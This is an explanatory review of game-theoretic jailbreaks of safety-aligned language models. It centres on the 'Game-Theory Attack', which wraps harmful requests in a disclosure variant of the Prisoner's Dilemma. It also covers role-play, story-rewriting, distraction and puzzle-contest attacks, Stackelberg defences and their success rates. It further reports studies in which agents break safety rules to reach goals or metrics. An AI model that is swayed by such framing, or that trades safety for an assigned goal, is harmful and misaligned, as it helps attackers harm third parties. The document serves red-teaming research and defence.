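# Game-theoretic scenario framing as a jailbreak of safety-aligned language models

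## What a game-framed jailbreak is

Companies that release language models train them to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a crime, and models with this training are called safety-aligned. A jailbreak is an input that gets such a model to answer a request its training should have made it refuse. Many jailbreaks rely on scenario framing, in which the attacker places the request inside a story or a task instead of making it directly. In a game-framed jailbreak, the scenario is a game in the economist's sense, with players, moves and payoffs, and its rules reward the player who reveals the most.

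Sun, Zhang and colleagues introduced the method in *To Survive, I Must Defect* (November 2025) and called it Game-Theory Attack (GTA). They report success on more than 95% of harmful test requests against GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. They theorise that it works because a model placed in the game can come to favour winning over answering safely. This is a conjecture, and the success could have more ordinary causes.

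### How a model learns to refuse

Developers first train a language model on an enormous collection of writing to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). The resulting model can continue almost any text, including text its developers don't want it to produce. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes the usual stages that turn this model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example requests paired with good replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare replies, a separate reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model trains to produce replies that the reward model scores highly.

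Refusals can enter at either stage. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives a plain account of how fine-tuning puts them there. Developers mix ordinary request-and-reply pairs with harmful requests paired with refusals, and adjust the model's parameters θ to minimise

L(θ) = −E[ Σ_t log π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t) ]

Here x is the request, y_t is the t-th token of the desired reply, y_<t is the part of the reply before it, and π_θ is the probability the model assigns to that token. In this formula, a refusal is one more text to imitate. No term represents harm, so the model learns whatever features of a request predict a refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* reports, crediting Bianchi and colleagues, that a training set with only about 5% refusal pairs often produces safe replies to about 95% of toxic prompts.

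It is less clear which features the model has learned. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) gave o3, a reasoning model with refusal training, two requests for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge. The model fully answered the request that read like an engineering exercise but refused the one that was a little more open about its purpose. They explain this by arguing that refusal training teaches a model to judge the user's apparent intent, which is easy to obscure. Scenario framing changes the apparent intent of a request, though it may have other effects too.

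OpenAI's newer method, which it used for GPT-5, focuses on the reply rather than the request. During reinforcement learning, each reply receives a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product, r = h × s. A fully helpful but clearly unsafe reply gets 1 × 0 = 0, while a refusal that offers useful alternatives might get 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. A story wrapped around the request should therefore matter less, although the models that assign the scores still process the prompt, so the story could in principle affect their scores too.

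The mechanism behind refusal can also vary. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, used three different methods to train three open models of eight to nine billion parameters to refuse, and found that the method changed how the model computes a refusal internally. No method achieved all three of their goals, which were refusal that does not depend on a few fragile components, no loss of general ability, and behaviour that small edits can correct. Because the mechanism can vary, we may learn little about one model's refusals from an attack that defeats another's.

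### What the attacker can see

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, gave an early formal definition of a jailbreak attack. Given a prompt P that asks for something the model should refuse, the attacker submits a modified prompt P′ in the hope of getting an on-topic response to P. They sorted outcomes into refusals, on-topic responses and unclear cases, but did not grade the responses for accuracy or quality, so a vague or mistaken answer could count as a success. Later researchers mostly use a judge, which is a model or rule for determining whether an answer counts as a success. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful test requests for which the attack succeeds according to the judge.

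Attacks also differ in how much access to the model they require. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can calculate which changes to an input make a forbidden answer more likely, while a black-box attacker can only send prompts and read the replies. NIST points out that some services fall in between because they let users adjust the randomness of the output or see the probabilities behind each word. Sun and colleagues assume a black-box attacker who sees only the final text, through a website or a programming interface (API), and can hold a conversation of one or several turns. The attacker may also use any prompt customisation the API offers. This is slightly more freedom than Wei and colleagues allowed, since their attackers could not change the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) or rewrite earlier messages.

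Black-box access is the realistic assumption for commercial models, whose owners keep the weights private. It also limits what an experiment can establish, because different internal processes can produce the same text, and someone who sees only the text cannot tell them apart. Sun and colleagues therefore refer to a model's effective objective, meaning the goal the model behaves as if it were pursuing, whatever happens inside it.

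### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The game at the centre of GTA is a variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950. In the familiar story the police hold two suspects in separate rooms. Each can cooperate with the other by staying silent, or defect by informing on them. Neither knows what the other will do. With the payoffs as points, where more is better, the game looks like this (player 1's points come first in each cell):

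| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the table, if player 2 cooperates, player 1 earns 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If player 2 defects, player 1 earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning a choice that does better than the alternative whatever the other player does. The table is symmetric, so the same holds for player 2.

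A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing their own choice alone. Mutual defection is one, because a player who switches to cooperation drops from 1 point to 0. It is the only one, because either player can go from 3 to 5 by abandoning mutual cooperation, and when only one player defects, the other can go from 0 to 1 by defecting too. The dilemma is that two players who each choose what is best for themselves get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

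Economists call the four payoffs temptation (T, here 5), reward (R, 3), punishment (P, 1) and sucker's payoff (S, 0). The argument holds for any numbers where T > R > P > S.

The payoff table determines whether a strategy is dominant, but players do not always choose the dominant strategy. When Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play a hundred rounds, the pair often cooperated, though repetition changes the strategic problem because a player can punish a defection in a later round. Similarly, a language model may or may not respond to the payoffs at all when a prompt describes a game in which disclosure is the dominant strategy.

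### From role-play to games

GTA is the latest in a line of scenario attacks and borrows from each of the earlier ones. Those are now dated because they targeted models that developers have long since replaced, such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-2.

Role-play jailbreaks came first. For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared online between December 2022 and December 2023. The paper is named after a type of prompt that asks the model to play a character who never refuses. In November 2023, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2023) moved from characters to whole settings in *DeepInception*, placing fictional scenes inside one another, which researchers call scenario nesting. Their inspiration was Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an authority figure talked participants into giving what they believed were electric shocks.

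Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, used no fictional scenario and instead treated the model as a person to be persuaded. They drew their catalogue of techniques from decades of social science. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), a later classification of jailbreaks, counts forty techniques in that catalogue, grouped into thirteen strategies. Meanwhile, other researchers automated jailbreaking by having one language model write attacks on another while a judge scored them.

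GTA combines these strands. Sun and colleagues credit the persuasion research for the idea that a prompt can change the preferences a model behaves as if it has. To this they add the payoff structure. But when choosing attacks for comparison, they describe scenario nesting and role-play as essentially similar to their own method. This raises the question of how much the payoffs add to what a good story would achieve without them.

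### How GTA works

An attack begins with a scenario, a written set of roles and rules. In the main version, two prisoners face an interrogator, and the harmful request is the subject of the interrogation. The prisoners play a disclosure game, a variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which revealing more always leads to a better outcome for the player. The target model plays both prisoners, while the attacker writes the rules and takes no part in the game.

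The attack then proceeds in up to five rounds. In each round, the target writes both roles in one exchange, and a judge model grades the result. The run stops if the grade reaches the threshold for success. Otherwise, the target receives another message and tries again. Most successful runs end within two rounds.

In the simplest version, a fixed, neutral sentence is enough as the message between rounds. The fuller version adds an attacker agent, a second language model that plays the interrogator, reads the target's output and picks its next move from seven strategies. Several of these come from game theory, such as tit-for-tat, which answers cooperation with leniency and refusal with more pressure. In most experiments, Sun and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model even at the time, as the attacker.

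Other games can replace the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Dollar Auction, the losing bidder also pays, so each bidder has a reason to keep raising; GTA's version replaces money with information. In the Keynesian beauty contest, players win by predicting what others will favour, and GTA's version has them predict what an automatic scorer will reward. In both of GTA's versions, a more detailed answer scores higher. A language model can also write new stories around the same rules. Sun and colleagues present this as an advantage over any single fixed prompt, because a defender can learn to recognise one story. Another optional component, unrelated to the game, is aimed at the separate filter models that some providers place in front of the target.

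### Games between attacker and defender

In GTA, Sun and colleagues also use game theory to describe the attack itself. They model the conversation as a game between attacker A and target B over a limited number of periods. In each period, A submits a message, B samples a reply from a probability distribution, a monitor scores the reply, and the process either stops or continues. They assume that B's distribution stays fixed and does not adapt to the attacker, so B hardly counts as a player. The attacker is solving a single-agent decision problem, searching for inputs that get the reply it wants from a random process.

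A separate body of research does treat both sides as strategic, and its titles can look confusingly similar to GTA's. This research usually uses Stackelberg games, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower observes it and responds as well as possible. *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (Han and Zhu, 2025) makes the defender the leader. At each turn the defender accepts, rejects or redirects the attacker's message, and the attacker then chooses a follow-up. A jailbreak gives the attacker +1 and the defender −1, and any other ending gives both 0. Solving such a game backwards from its last move can reveal risks that a turn-by-turn filter would miss, such as a polite redirection that looks safe but allows a successful follow-up.

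The full game is far too large to solve because the moves include every possible prompt, so Han and Zhu examine the neighbourhood of the current conversation. Suppose the model blocks a prompt, but 40 of 100 close variations would get through. The average success rate nearby is 0.4, and they class the position as fragile even if the last reply was safe. Their defence simulates such variations in advance and blocks the dangerous region, aiming to bring the average below a small tolerance ε. One problem with the payoffs is that the defender gets 0 for both a blocked conversation and a harmless, helpful one, so refusing everything would be an optimal strategy.

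In *Automatic Dialectic Jailbreak*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reverse the order and let the attacker move first. Two language models play attacker and defender in a kind of debate. The attacker proposes a strategy, the defender looks for its weaknesses, and the attacker revises it. The aim is to produce varied attacks that work against known defences.

Developers of training methods also treat jailbreaking as a game between an attacker and a defender. Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, have one model play both roles in turn. They found that an attacker trained on its own came to repeat a few patterns, while self-play kept the attacks diverse. Paulus and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, use a separate model for each role. Later papers include *Learning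 to Attack and Defend* (June 2026), *GPT-Red* (July 2026), which trains one attacker alongside a collection of defenders, and *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (October 2026).

All of this research uses game theory to describe the contest between attacker and defender, and the prompts themselves need not mention a game. The attack in Han and Zhu's worked example is ordinary role-play, with no payoffs in it. The success of a Stackelberg defence therefore doesn't show whether payoffs in a prompt sway a model, nor does a high success rate for GTA support Stackelberg models of security.

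### What is in dispute

The central disagreement is about why the framing works. Sun and colleagues propose a "template-over-safety flip", in which the scenario's rewards outweigh the model's preference for a safe answer. The rival explanation is that the game is another fictional disguise, and the model fails to treat the request as harmful because it is part of a story. These explanations roughly match two ways that Wei and colleagues had already described for safety training to fail. One is competing objectives, where training to follow instructions conflicts with training to be safe, and the other is mismatched generalisation, where the model understands a kind of input that its safety training never covered. A prisoner scenario could plausibly trigger either failure, and we cannot determine which from a high success rate alone.

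GTA describes the target's behaviour with quantal response, an economic model of choice in which a player picks better options more often than worse ones, but not always. The formula might explain why models comply under this framing, or it might only redescribe their compliance in terms of payoffs. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof of the conjecture from the inner workings of any model.

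Finally, the size of the effect is uncertain. The headline rates depend on which requests the testers chose, how many times they tried each one and the judge's criteria for success. The rates also come mostly from models released in 2024 and early 2025, and they varied even among those models. Claude 3.5 refused much more often than the rest.

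## The case that the game changes what the model is trying to achieve

Sun and colleagues say that GTA's prompts openly carry jailbreak intent, and small filter models detected them easily. If a filter can detect that the request is harmful, the target model presumably can too. The strongest form of their view is that the model recognises the harm and favours safe answers as much as before, but the game gives it a second goal that outweighs that preference.

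### Adding the scenario's reward to safety

Sun and colleagues give every possible answer y a safety score q(y) from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). Elsewhere in the paper, they also use q for how much a prisoner discloses and for the attacker's measure of risk, where a high score means unsafe. Taken literally, this notation would have the attacker and the safety-aligned target maximising the same number. In the formulas below, q always means safety, and a = 1 − q means disclosure.

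When someone makes a harmful request directly, they assume that only safety matters. The model behaves as if it were maximising u(q(y)), where u is a function that rises with safety, so a refusal comes out on top. They leave out the model's tendency to follow instructions, on the grounds that safety dominates it for requests of this kind. The game then adds a second term:

U(y) = u(q(y)) + λ·G(y)

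Here G(y) is the reward that the scenario's rules attach to the answer, and λ, which is zero or more, is the weight of the scenario beside safety. (The paper writes G as T, but T is also the temptation payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma.)

To see when the model would switch, take one safe answer and one risky answer and subtract:

U(risky) − U(safe) = λ·[G(risky) − G(safe)] − [u(q(safe)) − u(q(risky))]

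The first bracket is what the risky answer gains in the scenario, and the second is what it loses in safety. The total is positive, and the model favours the risky answer, exactly when λ times the scenario gain exceeds the safety loss. This is the template-over-safety flip. "Favours" means "gives more often", since the paper uses quantal response to turn the totals into probabilities. Suppose the safety loss is 6 and the scenario gain is 4. The model favours the safe answer when λ = 1, because 4 is less than 6, and the risky one when λ = 2, because 8 is more than 6. The switch comes at λ = 1.5. The function u is the same throughout, so the preference for safety has not weakened.

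The inequality follows algebraically from the objective. The conjecture is that a real model behaves as if its objective had this form, and that a prompt can make the scenario's weight large enough to matter. Sun and colleagues do not estimate u, G or λ for any model, so they cannot predict which requests should flip. They also print the objective a second time with a misplaced bracket, which puts the scenario's reward inside the safety function. The condition above follows from the first version.

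The claim is only about the model's effective objective. Sun and colleagues assume that the model's answers depend on context and incentives, and they take no position on its true internal goals.

### The disclosure game

For the flip to happen, the scenario's reward has to rise with disclosure. Sun and colleagues arrange this by altering the Prisoner's Dilemma. Cooperating now means staying silent or vague, and defecting means disclosing more. They also swap two of the four payoff labels. R, which normally rewards the players for mutual silence, becomes the reward for mutual disclosure, and P becomes the punishment for mutual silence. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the table looks like this:

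| | Player 2 stays silent | Player 2 discloses |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 stays silent** | 1, 1 | 0, 5 |
| **Player 1 discloses** | 5, 0 | 3, 3 |

If player 2 stays silent, player 1 gets 5 by disclosing and 1 by staying silent. If player 2 discloses, player 1 gets 3 by disclosing and 0 by staying silent. Disclosure is the dominant strategy, as defection is in the ordinary game.

An answer can also be partly forthcoming, so the paper lets each prisoner choose a disclosure level between 0 (silence) and 1 (full detail). Call the two levels a₁ and a₂. Player 1's reward is

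G₁(a₁, a₂) = R·a₁a₂ + T·a₁(1 − a₂) + S·(1 − a₁)a₂ + P·(1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

This is a weighted average of player 1's payoffs in the four cells of the table. When both players disclose everything, only the first term is left and player 1 gets R. With the numbers filled in, the formula simplifies to

G₁ = 1 + 4a₁ − a₂ − a₁a₂

Suppose player 2 discloses half of what there is to tell, so a₂ = 0.5. Player 1 then gets 0.5 points for silence, 2.25 for disclosing half and 4 for disclosing everything. The derivative shows that more disclosure always pays, whatever player 2 does:

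∂G₁/∂a₁ = (R − S)a₂ + (T − P)(1 − a₂) = 3a₂ + 4(1 − a₂) = 4 − a₂

Since a₂ lies between 0 and 1, the slope lies between 3 and 4, so player 1 does best at a₁ = 1. By symmetry, player 2 does best at a₂ = 1. Full disclosure by both is therefore the only equilibrium, because a player at any lower level could gain by disclosing more. Sun and colleagues consider adding a bonus for whichever prisoner gives more detail than the other. The bonus makes the slope steeper for the player who is ahead and leaves the equilibrium in the region of mutual disclosure.

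This calculation has no safety term. It describes a prisoner who cares only about points, but a safety-aligned model is supposed to give weight to safety as well. To combine the two parts of the theory, suppose each prisoner loses 6 units of safety by moving from silence to full disclosure, with the loss proportional to the amount disclosed. Full disclosure then brings a scenario gain of λ(4 − a₂) and a safety loss of 6.

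- If λ is above 2, the gain exceeds the loss whatever the other prisoner does, and full disclosure by both is still the only equilibrium.
- If λ is below 1.5, the loss is always larger, and both prisoners do best to stay silent.
- If λ is between 1.5 and 2, a prisoner does best to disclose when the other is silent and to stay silent when the other discloses everything. Full disclosure by both is no longer an equilibrium.

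So the game makes full disclosure optimal only for a model that already gives the game enough weight, and the payoff table does not determine that weight.

### Deadlock

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry describes the common view that the puzzle illustrates a conflict between individual and group rationality. The disclosure game has no such conflict. Each prisoner gets a payoff of 3 if both disclose and 1 if both stay silent, so the choice that is best for each is also better for the pair.

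Game theorists call this game Deadlock. In Stanford University's *Other Dilemmas*, a player gets 3 for defecting alone, 2 when both defect, 1 when both cooperate and 0 for cooperating alone. These outcomes rank in the same order in the disclosure game. *Other Dilemmas* gives the example of two countries that fail to reach an arms control agreement because they do not want to disarm.

The swapped labels make the change easy to miss. The condition T > R > P > S looks exactly like the one for a Prisoner's Dilemma, but with the labels in their usual places it would read T > P > R > S. Sun and colleagues point out that mutual disclosure leaves the players better off than mutual silence, but they still call the game a Prisoner's Dilemma.

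This counts against the idea that a classical dilemma drives the effect, because the payoffs contain no tension between self-interest and the common good. They award more points for more detail, as do GTA's other games. A scoring scheme for a single player, with no opponent and no strategy, could offer the same incentive. Adding the game to a plain role-play did raise the success rate in the paper's comparison, but that comparison does not separate the effect of the strategic structure from the effect of the reward for detail.

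This does little to weaken the flip conjecture, which requires only that the scenario's reward rise with disclosure. Deadlock arguably meets that requirement better than a real dilemma would, partly because the target model writes both prisoners' lines. In the classical game, an author who wanted the best combined result for the two characters would keep both silent, for a total of 6 points instead of 2. In the disclosure game, the total is 6 if both disclose and 2 if both stay silent, so a model could arrive at full disclosure by pursuing either one prisoner's interest or their joint interest.

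The dilemma might still influence the model as a story. Discussions of the Prisoner's Dilemma are common in the kind of text that models train on, and they usually explain that the rational prisoner confesses. A model could be repeating that lesson without responding to the numbers in the prompt, in which case incentives would not be outweighing safety.

### Competing objectives

Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to be safe, and Wei and colleagues described in 2023 how these objectives can compete. An attacker can write a prompt for which a refusal would be a poor continuation or would break harmless-looking instructions, so that the model cannot satisfy all three objectives.

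They supported this by altering their own attacks. One attack gave GPT-4 instructions that were hard to follow while refusing, and GPT-4 produced on-topic answers to 25% of 32 harmful requests. When they inverted the instructions, the figure fell to zero, so the content of the instructions mattered and not just the presence of extra text.

Wei and colleagues traced the problem to the training objective. Their example was InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that they say GPT-4 was based on. Its training rewarded replies that people preferred, but also penalised the model for moving too far from its original output probabilities and for getting worse at predicting ordinary text. Safety therefore competed with other aims even during safety training, and they argued that larger models would not change this. They could confirm their hypothesis only indirectly, because the companies kept the details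 of the models private.

Wei and colleagues locate the conflict between objectives in the model before any attack. In GTA, Sun and colleagues leave instruction-following out of their baseline, and the rival objective comes from the prompt. The two accounts are compatible if a scenario gets its weight from instruction-following. A model trained to follow instructions will tend to accept the rules of a game, including the rule that defines winning. The scenario weight λ would then partly reflect how strongly that training pulls against safety. This seems the most natural way to combine the two accounts, though neither paper tests it.

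*Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) found a similar conflict in the reward models that guide training. It compared reward models trained for helpfulness, for harmlessness and for both. Those trained for one objective generally did best on tests of that objective, and those trained for both did not consistently match them. The two aims did not always conflict, since reward models trained for harmlessness did better than those trained for helpfulness on tests that penalise replies for looking helpful while being misleading or imprecise.

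### Evidence from inside models

Sun and colleagues offer no evidence of this kind for the flip. But researchers studying other jailbreaks have looked inside models, and some of their findings resemble a competition.

Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, examined an attack that exploits a model's tendency to carry on with a text. In two small and fairly old models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they looked for attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that affected how often the attack succeeded. Switching off some heads, which they called safety heads, made the attack succeed more often, while switching off others, which they called continuation heads, made it succeed less often.

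The researchers then amplified the heads instead of turning them off. Against Llama-2, the attack normally succeeded on 16% of the requests in AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Amplifying three safety heads fivefold cut this to 4.4%, and amplifying three continuation heads raised it to 64.2%. Because the researchers intervened on the heads directly, this is evidence of causation, not just correlation. But safety was competing with the model's tendency to continue a text, which has nothing to do with payoffs. The experiment also limited replies to 32 tokens, enough to show that a model had begun to comply but not how far it would go.

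A second group of studies more directly addresses whether a jailbreak outweighs a model's caution or gets around it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared a model's internal states at two points in the prompt. At the end of the user's instruction, the states for harmful instructions tended to cluster together whether or not the model refused them. At the end of the prompt, after the formatting tokens that follow the instruction, the states clustered by whether the model would refuse.

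To test whether the harmfulness and refusal signals were distinct, Zhao and colleagues altered each in turn and asked the model whether a harmless instruction could cause harm. Strengthening the harmfulness signal made it answer yes, but strengthening the refusal signal generally did not, even though that change made the model refuse harmless instructions when it was given them directly. *HARC* (2026) also found that the two signals diverge, most clearly in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and that the pattern holds across five model families.

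Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stays strong. Persuasion prompts, the kind that inspired GTA, may be among them. On Qwen2, a detector built from the harmfulness signal correctly classified 75% of harmful persuasion prompts, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a dedicated filter model.

If the disclosure game works in the same way, it would be hard to argue that the story stops the model from noticing the harm. But this would not show that a reward had outweighed the harm, because an unfamiliar format might fail to trigger a refusal even without an incentive. Results from persuasion prompts alone cannot settle this, and Zhao and colleagues did not test games.

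### Evidence from behaviour

Research on agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps, shows that incentives can make them less safe without a jailbreak. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) tested eight models in simulated economies. Even when no user or other character asked for a violation, the models broke safety rules 10.1% (GLM-5) to 29.5% (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) of the time, with GPT-5.4 at 11.4%. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) reports that agents sacrifice safety when they cannot reach their goal within the rules. Stronger reasoning made the problem worse because the models used it to justify their violations.

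The most telling result on this question comes from *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, 2025), in which an agent's success depends on a performance metric. Some models broke constraints to improve the metric and later judged their own conduct unethical. These models could evidently recognise what was wrong with their actions when asked, although they may not have made that judgement while acting. The experiments come close to what the flip conjecture describes, but the metric is part of the agent's assigned task, whereas the points in GTA's disclosure game go to a fictional prisoner.

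The conjecture also requires that prompts can change how much weight a model gives a goal. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, found that prompts can do this in a much milder setting than jailbreaking. They used a model of polite speech from cognitive science, in which a speaker chooses words by a weighted sum of three aims: being informative, being kind and making a certain impression. They asked models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI what someone would say about, for instance, a friend's disappointing cake, and estimated the weights from the answers.

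Telling the models to be informative, or to make the listener feel good, shifted the weights in the same directions for all three companies' models, and by more than in people given the same goals. Murthy and colleagues caution that the three aims come from research on humans and may not be the best description of a language model. The same caution applies to a formula made of safety and points. The result also gives little idea of how far a prompt could shift the weight on safety, because developers don't train models to protect tact about a cake against attackers.

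The additive form is a stronger claim than saying that two goals compete. If the terms add, a given reward should have the same effect whatever harm it is weighed against. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) tested a closely related idea on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*. They combined 14 goals with 18 harms to make 252 conflicts. In each conflict, the model could do the harm and preserve its assigned goal, or refuse and lose it.

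They first had the model compare goals only with other goals, and harms only with other harms, which gave each goal a score for importance and each harm a score for severity. They then used the scores to predict the model's choices in the conflicts:

log-odds of the harmful choice ≈ α + b·importance − c·severity

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, so zero means an even chance. Apart from the constant α, the formula has the same form as the flip condition, where the choice tips towards harm when the weighted goal exceeds the weighted harm.

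On conflicts left out of the fitting, the formula explained 56% of the variation, compared with 23% for goal importance alone and 30% for harm severity alone. Letting a goal's effect depend on the harm raised the figure only to 59%. An additive version that fitted a separate effect for every goal and harm reached 81%, so most of the simple formula's error came from the importance and severity scores, not from the assumption that the effects add up. Adding the effects is a good first approximation, at least for this one model.

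Two other results from Jaipersaud and Creager make it harder to apply that finding to GTA. When they placed 94 of the conflicts in short fictional scenarios, the model refused much more often, so putting a goal in a scenario does not automatically make the model give it more priority. They then kept the scenarios fixed and changed only the form of the reply. The model chose the harmful action 48% of the time when it described its next action in a sentence, and 74% of the time when it had to issue the action as a tool call, a structured command to a piece of software.

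The goals and harms were the same in both cases, and only the format changed. Someone who saw only the replies might have concluded that the model had acquired a new objective. GTA also changes the format, by having the model write a dialogue between two prisoners instead of answering a user.

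## The case that the game is one more fictional disguise

A disclosure game gives a model an incentive, but it is also a story, an unusual format and a fairly demanding writing task. Any of these could lead the model to answer a harmful request even if its objective stayed the same. On this view, a film script or a quiz would work as well as prisoners and points, as long as the request no longer resembled the ones the model had learned to refuse.

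This view has three versions. The mismatched generalisation version holds that safety training covers fewer situations than the model can handle, so in an unfamiliar setting the model keeps its abilities but not its caution. The role-play version holds that the model is continuing a character, and a character in a crime story may say things an assistant would not. The distraction version holds that a demanding task crowds out whatever check would have produced a refusal.

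Sun and colleagues observe that small filter models easily detect GTA's prompts. This need not count against any of the three, even though it suggests that the disguise is poor, because the filter is only used to spot attacks, while the target model is asked to write a dialogue. The filter can flag a prompt as a jailbreak even if the target model processes it as fiction.

### Settings that safety training missed

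Wei and colleagues' clearest example of mismatched generalisation was a request written in Base64, which encodes text as strings of letters and digits. GPT-4 had apparently learned enough Base64 from its general training to follow instructions written in it. Its safety training had probably included no Base64, and it answered harmful requests. The researchers warned that larger models could make the problem worse by gaining abilities that safety training does not cover, and argued that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

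A prisoner dialogue is written in plain language, so the mismatch would have to be subtler. The model may have learned to refuse when it answers a user as an assistant, but seen few examples of refusing when asked to write two characters' lines under scoring rules.

The comparison of attacks in the GTA paper gives this some support, since an attack can evidently reach very high success rates without an incentive, at least on some models. FlipAttack, one of the rival methods, scrambles the text of a request and offers the model no reward. Sun and colleagues report that on the 520 requests in AdvBench, with GPT-4o as the judge, FlipAttack and GTA both succeeded 99.42% of the time against DeepSeek-R1. Against Claude 3.5, FlipAttack succeeded 69.62% of the time and GTA 72.50%. GTA did far better on other models, with 97.50% against 40.00% on GPT-4o mini, though it had up to five rounds and FlipAttack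 had one.

In the same comparison, fictional settings did not all work equally well. DeepInception, which places scenes inside one another, succeeded on 10.58% of the requests against GPT-4o. The "Do Anything Now" persona failed on every request against GPT-4o but succeeded on 69.81% against Gemini 2.0. Both attacks had been public since 2023, so OpenAI may have trained its models against them. That would fit mismatched generalisation, because a setting should stop working once safety training includes it.

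### Stories without payoffs

The best evidence that a story alone can jailbreak a model comes from an attack that uses no game-theoretic rewards. In *Jailbreak Mimicry*, Ntais (2025) trained a small model, Mistral-7B, to rewrite harmful requests as narrative ones, such as requests for a screenplay scene or a passage of a novel. The training set held 529 harmful requests, each paired with a story that had already worked on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. Ntais then tested the trained model on 200 unseen AdvBench requests, with one story for each.

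| Attack on gpt-oss-20b | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Direct request | 1.5% |
| Story by an untrained attacker model | 12.0% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 45.2% |
| Story by the trained attacker model | 81.0% |

The gap between 1.5% and 81% shows how effective a narrative can be without any points to win. But in the second row, where Llama-3-8B wrote the stories without special training, only 12% of them worked, so success depends heavily on which story the attacker tells. The conflicts in Jaipersaud and Creager's experiments also support this, since a fictional setting there made the model refuse more often.

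The trained attacker's stories also worked on other models, though unevenly. The same 200 prompts succeeded 79.5% of the time on Llama 3, 66.5% on GPT-4 and 33.0% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. For Llama 3, Ntais also counted answers that a filter removed after the model wrote them. On gpt-oss-20b, the rate was 93.1% for requests about hacking and 55.6% for requests about physical violence. If the story hid the harm completely, the type of harm should make little difference. The gap suggests that the disguise doesn't remove all of the model's caution, although violent requests may also be harder to turn into a convincing story.

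Ntais explains the success of the screenwriter framing in terms that Sun and colleagues might use. He says it "shifts the model's objective" towards an authentic narrative and away from safety. An attack can therefore be described as changing the model's objective even if it has no payoffs. Since a character can come with a goal, the role-play view is hard to distinguish from the objective-shift view unless someone specifies the new objective.

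### Crowding out the safety check

Some attacks surround the harmful request with many harmless tasks. In *SequentialBreak*, Saiem, Shanto and colleagues (2025) placed one harmful request in a series of harmless ones and sent them all as a single prompt. They used three settings: a bank of questions, an unfinished conversation between two characters, and a game in which the model plays through the levels of a mission. They wrote two templates for each setting and tested them on six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3. GPT-4o also served as a judge, along with Llama3-70B.

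All three settings had consistently high success rates. The question bank has no player and nothing to win, so the attack did not need a game. Saiem and colleagues think the attack works because the harmless items draw the model's attention away from the harmful one. The high success rates are compatible with that explanation but do not test it. Wei and colleagues had already classed a similar attack, which used a long run of unrelated instructions, as mismatched generalisation.

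In January 2026, Hu, Jiang and colleagues tried in *GAMBIT* to measure more directly what a game adds. Their attack on models that take both images and text has three parts: a puzzle made from a harmful picture, which the model has to piece together; a contest of intelligence in which the model is losing to a rival; and an automatic search for better wording after a refusal. They added the parts one at a time against GPT-4o, in two categories of 150 requests each, and counted a request as a success if any of five attempts produced an answer that a filter model classed as unsafe.

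| Parts of the attack | Self-harm requests | Animal requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Puzzle | 40.67% | 14.67% |
| Puzzle and contest | 69.33% | 37.33% |
| Puzzle, contest and search | 88.00% | 64.67% |

In Hu and colleagues' figures, the puzzle added 40.67 points for self-harm requests and the contest 28.66, while for animal requests the search added 27.34 and the contest 22.66. These results do not support their claim that the contest made the largest single contribution. The contest still had a substantial effect, but it introduced an expert role, rules and a score to beat all at once. The ablation has no version with the role and the rules but no rival, so we cannot tell how much of the gain came from the goal of winning.

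They offer two explanations themselves. One is that the prompt sets up a competing objective, as Sun and colleagues would say. The other is distraction, which they express as a budget. If R_total is the model's total capacity and R_task is what the task uses up, then

P(safe) = σ(R_total − R_task − τ)

where τ is the amount of capacity that safety requires and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. They present the formula as conceptual and do not measure its terms. It does make a prediction, which is that a more demanding task should always make a safe answer less likely.

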